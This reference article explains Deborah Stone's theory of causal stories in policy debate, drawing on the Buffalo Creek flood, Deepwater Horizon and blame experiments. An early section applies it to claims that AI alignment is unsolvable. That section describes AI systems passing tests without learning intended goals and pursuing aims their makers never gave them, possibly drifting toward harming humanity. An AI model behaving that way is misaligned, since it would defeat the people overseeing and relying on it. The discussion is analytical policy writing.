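# Fate or Human Choice: Causal Stories in Policy Debate and the Claim That AI Alignment Is Unsolvable

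## Fate, human control, and the claim that alignment is unsolvable

A causal story is an account, given in a policy dispute, of what caused a harm and who, if anyone, is responsible. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (first published in 1989, reprinted in 2022) that harms enter politics when people stop attributing them to accident or nature and begin to see them as caused by humans and preventable. A similar question arises over artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that no one can make a very capable AI system reliably safe, and people who accept this draw opposite lessons from it. Some conclude that companies must not build such systems, while others hear a prophecy of disaster. A well-documented 1972 flood in the West Virginia coalfields divided people in much the same way.

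### One flood, two accounts

Just before eight in the morning on February 26, 1972, a dam made of mining waste gave way above Buffalo Creek, in Logan County. It released 132 million gallons of black water into a narrow valley of coal camps. The water took three hours to travel the 17 miles to the town of Man. The flood killed at least 118 people, left seven more missing and made about 4,000 homeless. The dam belonged to the Buffalo Mining Company, a subsidiary of the Pittston Company.

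Pittston officials called the flood an "Act of God". According to West Virginia Archives and History's *Buffalo Creek*, they said the dam was "incapable of holding the water God poured into it." Charles Crumm, a minister and disabled miner from the area, answered before a citizens' commission, "I never saw God drive the first slate truck in the holler." He meant the trucks that had dumped the waste.

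Both accounts accept that rain fell, the water rose and the dam failed, but they emphasize different causes, and that choice changes what people can ask of government. If the rain was to blame, government owes the valley relief. Some relief did come. Federal officials set up mobile-home camps, and Governor Arch Moore proposed ten redevelopment projects, though the state's archivists count only 17 model homes and 90 apartments built out of 750 planned public housing units. If the dumping was to blame, someone must also find out who decided to put the dam there, hold them responsible, and prevent other companies from doing the same.

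*The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (1973), the report of the Governor's Ad Hoc Commission of Inquiry, traced the dam to the practice, as old as the coal industry, of dumping waste wherever haulage cost least. It condemned the "flagrant disregard" of Pittston and the industry for people living below such dumps. It also found fault with the dam laws, which it said were so loosely written that courts could hardly rule which agency had authority over a coal company's dam. A federal mine inspector had passed the Buffalo Creek dam as satisfactory four days before it broke.

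Their main remedy was a draft dam-safety law that would require a state certificate to build, enlarge or keep operating any dam above a certain size. Owners would have to bring in an independent engineer at least twice a year, and the state could drain a dangerous reservoir on its own authority and bill the owner.

The human account won the argument, but it led to less accountability and slower reform than one might expect. A grand jury indicted no one, and survivors settled out of court for an average of $13,000 each after legal fees, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *February 26 1972 Coal Mining Dam Collapses in Buffalo Creek*. Agreement on a human cause did make a remedy thinkable. Senator Moss recalled the flood when he opened a Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs hearing on a national dam-safety bill, and within six months of the disaster Congress had passed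 the National Dam Inspection Act. But according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, the government largely delayed putting the act into effect until the late 1970s, after several more dams had failed and more people had died.

### Conditions and problems

Before the flood, the dam at Buffalo Creek was what policy scholars call a condition, a bad state of affairs that people put up with because they do not think anyone can or should act on it. Many of the company's employees passed the dam every day on the way to work, and the commissioners found that they had raised little alarm. Residents had legal means to complain, but the commissioners thought these were buried so deep in statutory language that nobody in the valley knew of them. After the flood, people with the power to act believed they ought to act on the dam, which made it a problem in the sense used by the political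 scientist John Kingdon in his work on how issues reach a government's agenda. Scholars use the term problem definition for the contest over what a public problem is, what causes it and whose job it is to fix it.

A human cause does not settle that contest alone. Aaron Wildavsky, a founder of policy analysis as a discipline, wrote in *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* that "a difficulty is not necessarily a problem", because that depends on what he can do about it and whether trying is worth his while. His example was his inability to go to Mars, which he called a longing rather than a problem. On this view, whether a difficulty counts as a problem depends partly on whether it has a remedy. A harm for which nobody can suggest any remedy tends to be treated as a condition again, however many culprits people can name.

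People use causal stories to push a harm toward fate or toward human control. Stone sorted these stories into types, from pure accident to deliberate harm. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter built on her scheme, lists floods, fires and hurricanes as accidents that are no one's fault. But three commissions concluded that someone was at fault for the Buffalo Creek flood, and one of them, the citizens' commission, called the deaths murder. People fight over which type a harm belongs to, and the side that gets its type accepted has largely chosen the remedy.

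### Alignment, and three ways of calling it unsolvable

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable systems, train a system on data and feedback and then test the result, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A system can do well in the tests without having learned the intended goal. The worry is greatest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of what people can do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

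Some people use "alignment" to mean that a system follows its user's instructions, and others use it to mean that the system holds decent values even when it makes its own decisions. People also differ on what standard a solution must meet. The claim that alignment is unsolvable is easy to defend if a solution must come with a guarantee that covers every case forever, but much harder to defend if the system only has to be safe enough for its use, which is the standard engineers usually apply.

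The word "unsolvable" is also ambiguous, and its ambiguity is more harmful. It can mean that alignment is impossible in principle, that present methods cannot achieve it, or that nobody will achieve it in time.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on the limits of AI control, comes closest to arguing that alignment is impossible in principle. In 2021 he objected that no one had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that the control problem is "solvable, even in principle, much less in practice". This puts the burden of proof on the optimists but does not claim a proof that the problem is unsolvable. Computer scientists ordinarily check whether a problem belongs to a known unsolvable class before they spend money on it, and part of Yampolskiy's complaint is that the alignment field skipped that step.

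The writer Forrest Landry goes further and argues that alignment is impossible. Any AI runs on physical hardware and acts on a world far more complex than itself. To keep its effects within limits that humans can survive, it must detect and correct its own errors. But the components that detect errors have side effects too, so something must monitor them in turn, and a small effect can spread and grow during the checking. Meanwhile, the variants that persist are the ones that suit the machinery, which tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do. Landry concludes that even a system that starts out aligned will, over enough generations, drift towards making the world unlivable for people.

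Critics reply that an aligned and highly capable system would foresee this drift and design against it, much as people design against corrosion. Landry's defenders answer that no error-correcting code works across every level at once, from the transistor up to society, and that insisting otherwise assumes the point in dispute. They have a fair point about perfect control, but it is less clear that safety requires it. Engineers keep bridges standing without tracking every molecule of the steel, and Landry would have to show that the errors an AI misses must eventually add up to a lethal one. Neither side has a proof that the other accepts, and both can cite precedents from engineering, since perpetual motion turned out to be impossible and flying machines were eventually built after seeming impossible.

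Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever made the claim about present methods most plainly in 2023, when they were setting up a new alignment team at OpenAI. They wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". They reasoned that those techniques depend on human supervision, and that people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. They still hoped to solve the core of the problem within four years.

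Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding researcher of the field and one of its most pessimistic members, thinks alignment is unsolvable in the time available, though a few more decades might be enough. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that people were "not on course to solve in practice in time" the dangers it described. He argued that they would have to succeed on what he called the first critical try, meaning the first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it goes wrong. In the same passage he said he was not claiming that alignment is impossible in principle, though people often cite him as someone who thinks the problem is unsolvable.

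### Two questions and four answers

The debate tends to run together whether anyone can make the system safe and whether anyone can stop others from building it, though the two questions have little to do with each other. Safety is also broader than alignment. Some researchers hope to contain a system whatever its goals, and others hope to keep it a passive tool with no goals of its own, so a person could give up on alignment and still think the system can be made safe. The grid below combines the possible answers to the two questions. It is this reference's own, and neither Stone nor the parties to the AI dispute use it.

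| | Governments can stop the building | No one can stop the building |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can make the system safe | Wait until the problem is solved | Race to do it well |
| No one can make the system safe | Forbid it | Fate |

For someone who thinks a safe system is possible but a halt is not, the sensible course is to race to build it well. That means having the most careful developer get there first, spending heavily on safety research, and pressing other developers to copy what works. Some people who hold this view think the race should never have started, but that commercial and geopolitical rivalry has now made a pause unlikely.

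If governments can stop AGI development and safety is achievable, there is no reason to hurry. Governments can hold developers back until someone solves the safety problem, and use the time to work out what would count as a solution. Yudkowsky's position leads roughly to this conclusion. It has annoyed people who never want AGI built, one of whom calls its holders "conservative accelerationists" because they too would eventually build it.

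When people can build something but cannot make it safe, the answer is to forbid it. Norman Williams made this kind of demand in West Virginia in the 1970s, when he chaired the citizens' commission and asked the legislature to outlaw strip mining throughout the state. The governor's commission had concluded that companies could build safe dams out of coal refuse with sound engineering, so it asked for permits and inspections. Those who want a ban on AGI think that permits and inspections are not an option in their case, because there is no sound engineering for an inspector to look for.

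That leaves a system that no one can make safe or stop. A catastrophe is then like an approaching comet. Government can prepare people for it or keep them calm, but it has no one to regulate, and the harm is again a condition in the full sense of the word. Few people argue for this position outright. People reach it by accepting one speaker's claim that alignment is unsolvable and another's claim that the race can't be stopped.

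If alignment is unsolvable, that determines at most which row of the grid applies. Landry's argument concerns hardware, feedback and error correction, and even if every step held, it would contain nothing about chip factories, company boards or treaties. The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading here. Once physicists had shown that perpetual motion machines were impossible, nobody had to forbid them, because nobody could build one. But if safe AGI is impossible, unsafe AGI may still be possible, and the question of who will build it is as open as before.

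The sense of "unsolvable" also affects what a ban would have to look like. Impossibility in principle would justify a permanent ban, while a failure of present methods would justify a ban on systems built with those methods, which governments could lift when better methods arrive. The claim that alignment will not be solved in time is harder to classify, because the time available depends on how fast developers build, so the claim already assumes that they will not slow down much. If governments could slow them, some of the people who now call alignment unsolvable would have to move up a row in the table, to the cell where the advice is to wait.

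The two sides disagree about how people will react to hearing that alignment cannot be solved. One side expects them to see an AI catastrophe as a risk that identifiable companies would be choosing to take, and that legislatures could therefore prohibit. The other expects them to conclude that catastrophe is inevitable and give up. Which side is right depends on whether anyone can stop such AI systems from being built, whether the public comes to blame the machine or the companies that make it, and how people respond to a message that offers no technical solution.

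## Deborah Stone's account of causal stories

Pittston's officials and Charles Crumm were arguing about a dam, but people make the same kinds of argument in disputes over car crashes, oil spills and deaths at work. Stone set out a scheme for classifying these arguments in a 1989 article in *Political Science Quarterly* and used it again in the chapter "Causes" of her textbook *Policy Paradox* (2012).

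In the article, Stone argues that scholars who study how issues reach a government's agenda had said too little about how people come to see a harm as something humans can change. Her answer was that politicians, campaigners and companies persuade them. These groups put together accounts of who did what to whom, and they choose the account that will win support for their side.

In the book, Stone argues more broadly against the idea that governments make policy by fixing a goal, comparing the options and choosing the best one. Van Ostaijen and Jhagroe (2015) note that it first appeared in 1988 as *Policy Paradox and Political Reason*, and that the edition sold as the third is really the fourth. Stone treats arguing about causes as one tool among several, alongside symbols, numbers and appeals to interests. The types of cause are much the same as in the article, but the book has newer cases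 and names a stock plot that the article leaves implicit, the story of helplessness and control. In this story, a speaker reminds people that they had always thought some misfortune was out of their hands, then shows them that it isn't.

### Fate and control

Stone starts from two frameworks that people use to make sense of events, a distinction she took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. In the natural world, the realm of fate and accident, things happen without anyone directing them. We feel we have explained a storm once we can describe how a cold front met a warm front and produced it. In the social world, the realm of control and intent, things happen because somebody wanted something. We feel we have explained a strike or a murder when we know the motive and can connect it to what the person did.

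The two frameworks suggest different responses to harm. People respond to persuasion, bribes and threats, so it makes sense to try to change what they do and prevent harm before it occurs. Weather doesn't, so at most we can soften its effects. The mobile-home camps at Buffalo Creek fit the natural framework because they eased the effects of the flood, while the draft dam-safety law fit the social one because it was meant to prevent harm.

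Stone used the example of people who try to sweet-talk their computers to illustrate how useless influence is in the natural world. The example is dated, since people now get better results from a chatbot by wording their requests well. AI is hard to place in her scheme partly because it is a machine that people address as if it had motives.

A causal story therefore combines a factual claim with a moral one. An opponent can attack either, and someone who loses the factual argument often moves on to the moral one.

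### Two questions and four types

Many harms fall between the two frameworks because people helped cause them without intending to. Stone addresses these cases by asking whether someone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

If nobody acted on purpose and nobody intended the result, the cause is accidental. Stone's examples are weather, earthquakes, the rest of nature and "machines that run amok". If someone acted on purpose and got the result they intended, the cause is intentional. Her examples are oppression, successful conspiracies and government programmes that do what their designers wanted. Intentional causes can also be benign, as in a successful vaccination drive. Calling a cause intentional becomes an accusation when the result is harm, or when someone went ahead fully aware of the harm. Maricopa Community Colleges uses the example of cigarette makers who kept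 selling after they had received evidence that their product was dangerous.

Inadvertent causes are purposeful actions with results that nobody wanted. They include unforeseen side effects and conditions that turn a sensible plan into a harmful one. They also include neglect, carelessness and omission, so the category covers both a blameless official whose reform backfired and a manager who never checked the brakes. These cases differ greatly in fault, and a good deal of political argument takes place within this category.

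Mechanical causes are harder to grasp, because the result is intended even though nobody guides the action. People formed the intention earlier. Mechanical causes are "things that have no will of their own but are designed, programmed, or trained" by people to have certain effects. An unguarded punch press works exactly as its designer planned when it closes on whatever lies under it, including a hand. People can also be mechanical causes when they act on orders or by rote. Stone's examples include brainwashed people and agents who carry out someone else's wishes. A benefits clerk who turns away a hungry family over a missing signature would also fit.

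| | Someone intended the result | No one intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **No one guided the action** | Mechanical: machines that perform as designed, brainwashed people, agents carrying out another's will | Accidental: nature, weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |
| **Someone acted on purpose** | Intentional: oppression, conspiracies that work, programmes that work | Inadvertent: unforeseen side effects, intervening conditions, neglect, carelessness, omission |

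Machines appear twice in Stone's table, with opposite political effects. When a machine performs as designed, its effects can be traced to its designer. Stone groups machines that run amok with earthquakes as accidents, and the search for a cause ends there unless somebody asks who built, tested and sold the machine. Courts routinely ask this in product-liability cases, so the classification is only a starting point. But an AI system that pursues goals its developers never gave it closely fits the phrase "machines that run amok", so a disaster it caused would at first look like an accident.

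A single event can also involve several types of causal story. In January 2018 the state of Hawaii sent residents and tourists a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. According to Maricopa Community Colleges, a human error sent the message, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system. The error is an inadvertent cause, and the flaw is a mechanical one. Blaming the system was more comfortable for the officials, but it would become less so if someone asked who had bought a system with no ready-made way to withdraw a warning.

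### Moving a harm from box to box

Each side in a dispute tries to place the harm in the causal category that suits it best, and will settle for the next best if it can't defend the first.

Accusers try to show that the harm was intentional. This is the strongest charge they can make, because it means somebody wanted the harm or knowingly accepted it. It gives the audience a villain and government a reason to punish as well as prevent.

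The best defence for someone accused of causing harm is to call it an accident. Nobody owes damages for an earthquake, and no legislature can prevent one. A company that blames the rain also avoids making a new opponent, whereas a contractor or workers it blamed could hire lawyers, talk to journalists and produce documents of their own.

When the accused can't plausibly call the harm an accident, they claim it was inadvertent. They admit that they acted and that harm followed, but say they couldn't have foreseen it. In doing so they concede that a human being was in control, so opponents can argue that anyone who had bothered to look would have seen the danger. But the accused can still claim they acted in good faith, and the remedies are mild, such as training, better information or a warning label.

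Stone used workplace safety to show how small changes can alter a causal story. In management's version, workers know the machines are dangerous but leave off their protective gear to work faster. In labour's version, managers know about the hazard but don't maintain the equipment, hoping to get by without too many injuries. Both are stories of carelessness and differ only in who was careless. In a more radical version, the company deliberately saves money on safety because injured workers cost it less than guards would. The injury and the machine are the same in all three versions, but the third puts the harm in Stone's intentional category.

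Accusers can often make that last move with statistics, without a confession. A particular crash may be a surprise, but a steady crash rate lets a manufacturer predict roughly how many people its product will injure. Continuing to sell the product then starts to look like a decision to accept those injuries. Stone called this the argument from calculated risk. Employment law went through a related change in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when the US Supreme Court held that tests and diploma requirements could be unlawful if they disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no bearing on the job, even without proof that the company meant to discriminate.

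The calculated-risk argument would count too many harms as intended if people applied it everywhere. A highway department knows fairly well how many people will die on its roads next year, but hardly anyone says it intends those deaths. Ordinary morality and most criminal law distinguish foreseeing a harm from intending it. The argument tends to persuade when one party profits and another bears the risk, or when the party in control turned down a cheap precaution. It is weaker when the people at risk also benefit and have agreed to the tradeoff.

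According to Stone, books that launch a public issue often consist of one such move. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attributed the loss of wildlife to the careless use of pesticides rather than to nature. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed car injuries on manufacturers' choices instead of bad drivers.

Stone's fullest example is *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910), a study of work accidents in and around Pittsburgh by the lawyer Crystal Eastman. Eastman found 526 deaths at work in one county in a single year. Employers generally blamed the dead workers' carelessness, and the law favored employers. A worker usually recovered nothing if he had contributed to his own injury, if a fellow worker had caused it, or if he had known of the danger and stayed on the job.

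Eastman wrote that society had no warrant to interfere if investigators found that most accidents happened "because workmen are fools", but that it did if they found that many came from employers' lack of concern for safety. Her own evidence divided the responsibility, and she judged some deaths to be nobody's fault. But she found enough employer neglect to disprove the general rule that workers had themselves to blame, and Stone treats her book as a trigger for the state workers' compensation laws that followed.

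Eastman joined the New York commission that drafted one of the first of those laws in 1910. The state's highest court struck it down the next year, and New York had to amend its constitution before it could try again. Under the new system, employers paid for injuries regardless of who had caused them, which was unexpected because reformers had used a story about blame to get the issue onto the agenda.

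### Deepwater Horizon

The harm from the explosion of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in April 2010 moved through nearly all the boxes within a few years. The explosion killed 11 workers and started a leak that put more than 200 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over three months. BP was operating the well with a rig leased from Transocean, and Halliburton had done the cementing.

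Some politicians first suggested that the explosion was an accident. Within two weeks, Governor Rick Perry of Texas said it might have been an "act of God", the phrase Pittston had used in 1972. Rand Paul, then a Senate candidate in Kentucky, complained that people always wanted somebody to blame when sometimes accidents just happen.

BP itself could not rely on that for long, because the equipment had visibly failed. According to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the cement let natural gas into the drilling pipes, and the blowout preventer, a valve meant to seal the well in an emergency, did not seal it. A mechanical story suited BP, since the valve belonged to Transocean. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said on television that it "wasn't our accident", though he accepted responsibility for cleaning up the oil. But at a Senate hearing in May, BP's executive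 pointed to the blowout preventer, Transocean's pointed to BP as the operator in charge, and Halliburton's said his company had followed BP's plan for the well. President Obama called the performance a ridiculous spectacle.

Investigators then found human choices behind the failed parts. BP had used six of the devices that keep the pipe centred for cementing, though Halliburton had recommended 21 based on its modelling. BP had also sent home a crew that could have tested the cement. Rig workers had misread a pressure test that should have warned them. These stories of carelessness put the harm in Stone's inadvertent category.

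Two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Bart Stupak, tried to push it further. In June 2010 they wrote to Hayward listing five decisions that appeared to have raised the danger of a blowout in order to save time or money. Five years earlier, according to the Ford School, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City had killed 15 employees and injured another 180. A second disaster made it easier to argue that BP was taking calculated risks and had not just been unlucky.

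BP's own inquiry, published that September, instead said that no single action had caused the disaster and described "a complex and interlinked series of mechanical failures, human judgments, engineering design" and other factors. That may well be accurate, but it also spread the responsibility so widely that no one party could bear much of it.

The fine BP faced in court depended on which box the spill was put in. Under the Clean Water Act, the government could seek up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or up to $4,300 if the spill came from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In 2014 a federal judge, Carl Barbier, found BP grossly negligent and assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels for the purpose of the penalty. The finding of gross negligence, which moved the spill one step from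 accident towards intent, therefore raised BP's maximum fine from about $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion. The parties settled the penalty at $5.5 billion.

In *Framing Environmental Disaster*, the political scientist Melissa Merry studied the causal stories that environmental groups told about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She found that the groups blamed particular parties before the details of the explosion were known, a practice she called "blame-casting". They already had settled views about their opponents and causal stories ready to use. They also used the spill to assign blame for harms that had little to do with the events on the rig.

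Merry sees good tactical reasons for this. Public attention fades quickly after a disaster, and a group that waits for the official report may find that nobody is listening. A familiar story has also already been tested on supporters, and if the group keeps it general enough, new facts are unlikely to contradict it. In her account, the investigators' story changed with the discoveries, but many campaigners had reached their conclusion at the start, whether or not the investigation later supported it.

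### Causes with no one in charge

The explanation from BP's inquiry is of a kind Stone called complex cause, which doesn't fit well into the four boxes. Some harms seem to come from a whole system, institution or history that no single actor controls.

She described several versions. One comes from the study of complex technologies, where the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have so many parts, so tightly connected, that small failures will sooner or later combine in ways no operator can foresee or stop. Another concerns large organisations, where everyone responds sensibly to their incentives and the combined result is a disaster. A historical version concerns patterns that keep reproducing themselves. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), for example, John Gaventa argued that generations of defeat had taught people in a poor Appalachian coal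 valley not to challenge the company that dominated it.

Social scientists tend to like such explanations, which are often the best available. Stone thought they were nearly useless in politics, where they work much like natural causes. If nobody controls the whole, nobody could have intended the result, so it is hard to say who is responsible or where to start on a remedy. She saw a standing tension between scholars, who look for complex causes, and political actors, who need simple and immediate ones.

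Perrow's own conclusion suggests that Stone overstated the point. He thought nobody could make some systems safe, and he sorted technologies by how bad the worst accident would be and how easily society could do without them. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some others and keep improving the rest. No one on shift controls how small faults combine in a reactor, but somebody decided to build the reactor, and a government can reverse that decision. A complex story leads to fatalism when it stops at the accident, but it can support a ban if it goes back to the decision to build.

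But to take that step, Perrow had to persuade readers that the alternatives to nuclear power were good enough and that the decision was still open. When people already depend on a system, or think someone else will build it anyway, its complexity seems like fate again.

### From maker to seller to user

People who agree that humans caused a harm can still disagree about which humans. Most harms result from a long chain of causes, and a campaigner can single out almost any one of them.

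Stone took her main illustration from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield, who studied drinking and driving in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981). Gusfield noticed that Americans thought about road deaths almost entirely in terms of the drunken driver, whom they saw as morally at fault. They paid much less attention to other possible factors in the same crash, such as a car that protected its passengers badly, a dangerous road, or the lack of any other way for the driver to get home from the bar. One can attribute the deaths to the driver, the vehicle, the highway, the police who rarely enforced the law or the bar that kept serving drinks. Each choice, Stone wrote, will "locate the responsibility and burden of reform differently".

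Products sold in a market have an especially clear causal chain, from maker to seller to user, and American law holds different links responsible for different products. For alcohol, it long concentrated on the drinker, and many states later extended liability to bars that serve plainly drunk customers. For guns, it mostly punishes the person who fires. For illegal drugs, it punishes both sellers and users. These differences don't follow from any general theory about which link causes the most harm.

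Stone held that where blame lands depends more on the political strength of the groups involved, such as the gun lobby, than on statistical proof or causal logic. The gun industry's later history is good evidence for her view. In the late 1990s a number of American cities sued gun manufacturers and dealers, arguing that careless distribution had fed crime. In 2005 Congress barred most suits of that kind, though legislators had learned nothing new about what causes shootings.

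Prescription painkillers are a less clear case. For years public discussion centred on addicts and a few corrupt doctors. Then state governments and others sued the manufacturers and distributors, and documents about marketing came out in the litigation. In 2022 three large distributors and Johnson & Johnson finalised settlements worth up to $26 billion. The companies were powerful enough to delay the blame but not to prevent it.

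One could answer that the states were powerful too, but that answer shows a weakness in the claim. If observers judge a group's strength by whether it escaped blame, strength will always appear to explain who gets blamed. Testing the claim would require measuring strength beforehand and independently of who was blamed, for example by money, membership or seats on committees.

### What else a causal story does

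A successful causal story does more than assign blame. Stone listed other effects, which help explain why people fight so hard over causes after the harm is done.

A causal story can protect the existing order or challenge it. The old doctrine that workers assumed the risks of their jobs let factories carry on as they were, and Eastman's findings undermined it. By identifying a cause, a story may also require someone to stop an activity, carry it out differently, compensate victims or go to prison. These demands are separate, and a company may gladly pay compensation if that lets it go on as before.

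A causal story also implies who should fix the problem. If drunken drivers cause road deaths, the fixers are police officers and judges. If drinkers are ill, they are doctors and counsellors, and if the road is at fault, they are highway engineers. Each profession gains money and authority when its version wins. Stone observed that people with a favourite solution often look for a problem to attach it to, and they can use a causal story to connect the two. So when someone explains a harm, it helps to ask what job the explanation would give them. Their interest in the explanation doesn't show that it is false, since highway engineers may be right about the road.

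Finally, a causal story can create alliances among people who had nothing in common. Patients who took the same drug in different cities become a group when someone traces their illnesses to it. Shifting blame to another link in the causal chain can also change who is allied with whom. When a drunk driver kills someone and he alone is blamed, everyone else is against him, but if the bar shares the blame, his family and the victim's family may both have a claim against it.

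Stone thought a causal story was more likely to succeed if its backers had visibility and access to the media, if it suited widely held values, and if its remedy did not involve a radical transfer of wealth or power. She also thought that courts and science limit what people can successfully claim, because courts can hear evidence and issue binding verdicts, and science carries great authority on questions of fact.

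This is a little hard to reconcile with her statement in the 2002 edition of *Policy Paradox* that in politics causal theories "are neither right nor wrong". Taken literally, the sentence would make Eastman's count of the dead irrelevant except as theatre, and the Act of God as sound an explanation as the slate truck. A milder reading is more plausible and fits the rest of Stone's chapter better. Most harms have several real causes, so evidence can rule out a false story but often gives no basis for choosing between true ones. Engineers could show that the cement in BP's well had failed, but not that BP's share of the fault was 67 percent, because that figure depended on what the judge thought each company owed to the people on the rig.

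## Evidence on whether causal stories change blame and policy

Stone claimed that a causal story changes both whom people blame for a harm and what governments do about it. These claims need separate tests, because a voter may decide that food companies cause obesity and still oppose a tax on sweets, and a legislature may act on a harm whose cause most voters have never considered. Stone's cases, such as Eastman's study of deaths at work, usually included changes in both blame and policy, so they can't show whether one leads to the other.

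Researchers can test whether causal stories change blame by randomly assigning people to read versions of a story that differ in the cause, then comparing how they assign blame. They can't run such experiments on governments, so the evidence on policy consists of case histories and counts of how often arguments and laws change. This evidence is thinner, and scholars can more easily pick cases that support their views.

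### Harm done on purpose

In the 1990s, political scientists at Idaho State University drew on Stone's *Policy Paradox* to study the stories that interest groups told about bison in Yellowstone. In the preface to Jones, Shanahan and McBeth's *The Science of Stories* (2014), Mark McBeth recalls that journal reviewers were hostile to some of their early papers and criticized the methods. The group responded with the narrative policy framework, which divides a policy story into parts, such as the villain, the plot and the cause, so that researchers can vary them and measure the effect.

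One chapter of the book, by Elizabeth Shanahan, Stephanie Adams, Michael Jones and McBeth, concerns Stone's view that intent is the strongest charge an accuser can make. The chapter appears to rest on an experiment that Adams had reported two years earlier in her master's paper, *Individual Interpretation Matters* (2012). The experiment used a dispute over whether to return wild bison to public grassland in eastern Montana. Opponents said the bison would finish off farming in the state, and supporters wanted to undo the work of the commercial hunters who had nearly wiped out the bison in the 1880s. About 780 undergraduates answered six questions on the issue, read one of five texts and answered the questions again. Two texts supported the bison's return, two opposed it and one was neutral. On each side, one text described harm that somebody had caused deliberately, and the other described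 harm that somebody had caused unintentionally.

Students moved towards a text's position more reliably when it alleged intent. Adams split the readers by whether they had started out for, against or undecided, which gave six comparisons for each kind of cause. Stories of intent produced a statistically significant shift in five of the six, stories of inadvertent harm in two, and the neutral text in none. The test statistics and group sizes imply that the largest of the five shifts from stories of intent was a little under half a standard deviation of the change in opinion, and that the other four were between a fifth and a third. The largest was among students who had favoured the bison and then read the intentional case against them.

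These results support Stone's theory, but less strongly than the count of five to two suggests. Adams used one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they only look for a shift in the expected direction. With the more usual two-tailed tests, the count would be three to none. She also tested whether each kind of story had an effect, but not whether stories of intent had a larger effect than stories of inadvertence. One effect can be statistically significant and another fall just short even when the two differ little in size. The students answered right after reading, so we don't know whether the shift lasted.

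Separate psychology research suggests why a story of intent might persuade. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that people who thought a chief executive had made a mistake on purpose judged the harm to his employees 39 percent larger than people who thought it was an accident. In a follow-up, 55 people read about a man who had diverted a river and caused a water shortage, then briefly saw an itemised list of damages totalling $2,862. Those who believed he had acted by accident estimated the total at $2,753 on average, while those who believed he had acted on purpose estimated $5,120. The sample is small, but if the effect is real, an accuser who establishes intent also makes the harm look bigger, which gives a government more reason to attend to it.

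Psychologists have found that blame also affects judgments of intent. People who already dislike someone's character or motives blame him more and then judge his act more intentional. A company with a bad reputation is therefore easier to accuse of intent, whatever the story's merits. BP had this problem in 2010, five years after the Texas City explosion.

### How news reports place blame

Blame can also shift without anyone alleging intent. The planning scholar Tara Goddard led a study of how American news outlets report crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Her team had earlier read 200 articles, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists, according to *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* (Hannigan, 2021). Reporters repeatedly wrote that "a pedestrian was hit", which made the pedestrian the focus of the sentence and left out the driver. They also wrote "accident"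 instead of "crash". Hannigan compares omitting the driver to reporting that someone was hit by a hammer without mentioning who swung it.

In the experiment, which Goddard and her colleagues published in 2019, different readers saw different versions of a report on the same crash. Those who read the usual wording tended to blame the pedestrian. Readers were much less likely to blame the pedestrian when the report said "crash" and made the driver the subject of the sentences. Another version added crash statistics and a description of the road. Its readers shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road, and more of them supported lower speed limits and redesigned streets.

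A few words changed how people assigned blame, and the added context changed which remedy they preferred. But the experiment measured opinions about one crash just after people had read about it, whereas people normally read many reports in the usual wording. In the Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), Goddard says there is no widespread public pressure for safer roads although deaths keep rising, and thinks news writing is part of the reason. That is plausible, but her experiment could not test it.

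The version with statistics follows a distinction that the political scientist Shanto Iyengar drew in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991). Episodic news presents an issue through one event or person, such as a family that has lost its home, while thematic news presents it through trends, causes and policies. Iyengar found that American network news in the 1980s was mostly episodic. He then showed volunteers recorded newscasts that included one kind of story or the other, and asked them who had caused the problem and who should fix it. Viewers more often held poor people responsible for poverty after episodic stories, and society or government after thematic ones. The effect varied by issue and was largely absent for unemployment, which viewers blamed on the economy either way.

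Iyengar's work is awkward for campaigners, since vivid individual cases get stories on television. If viewers tend to blame the person they are looking at, a campaign that leads with one sympathetic victim may backfire. The bison and crash experiments suggest that campaigners can partly avoid this by also showing someone else causing the harm.

### Blame for obesity

An unusually large number of studies have tested whether blame for obesity leads to support for policy. *Obesity Metaphors* (Barry, Brescoll and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 1,009 Americans about seven ways of picturing the problem and about sixteen policies. The pictures people accepted predicted which policies they supported, even after accounting for their politics, health and background. According to the summary in *Clustering of attitudes towards obesity*, an Australian study, people who blamed a "toxic food environment" or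 manipulation by industry favoured government action more than people who blamed individual choices.

*Relationships Between Theoretically Derived Short-Term Outcomes and Support for Policy* reports a later survey of the American public. People who were one standard deviation higher in the belief that the environment causes obesity were 0.26 standard deviations higher in support for anti-obesity policies. They were also more likely to think that business and government should solve the problem, which added roughly another 0.12. Those are respectable figures for survey research, but the influence may run the other way, because people who already like regulation may find environmental explanations more agreeable.

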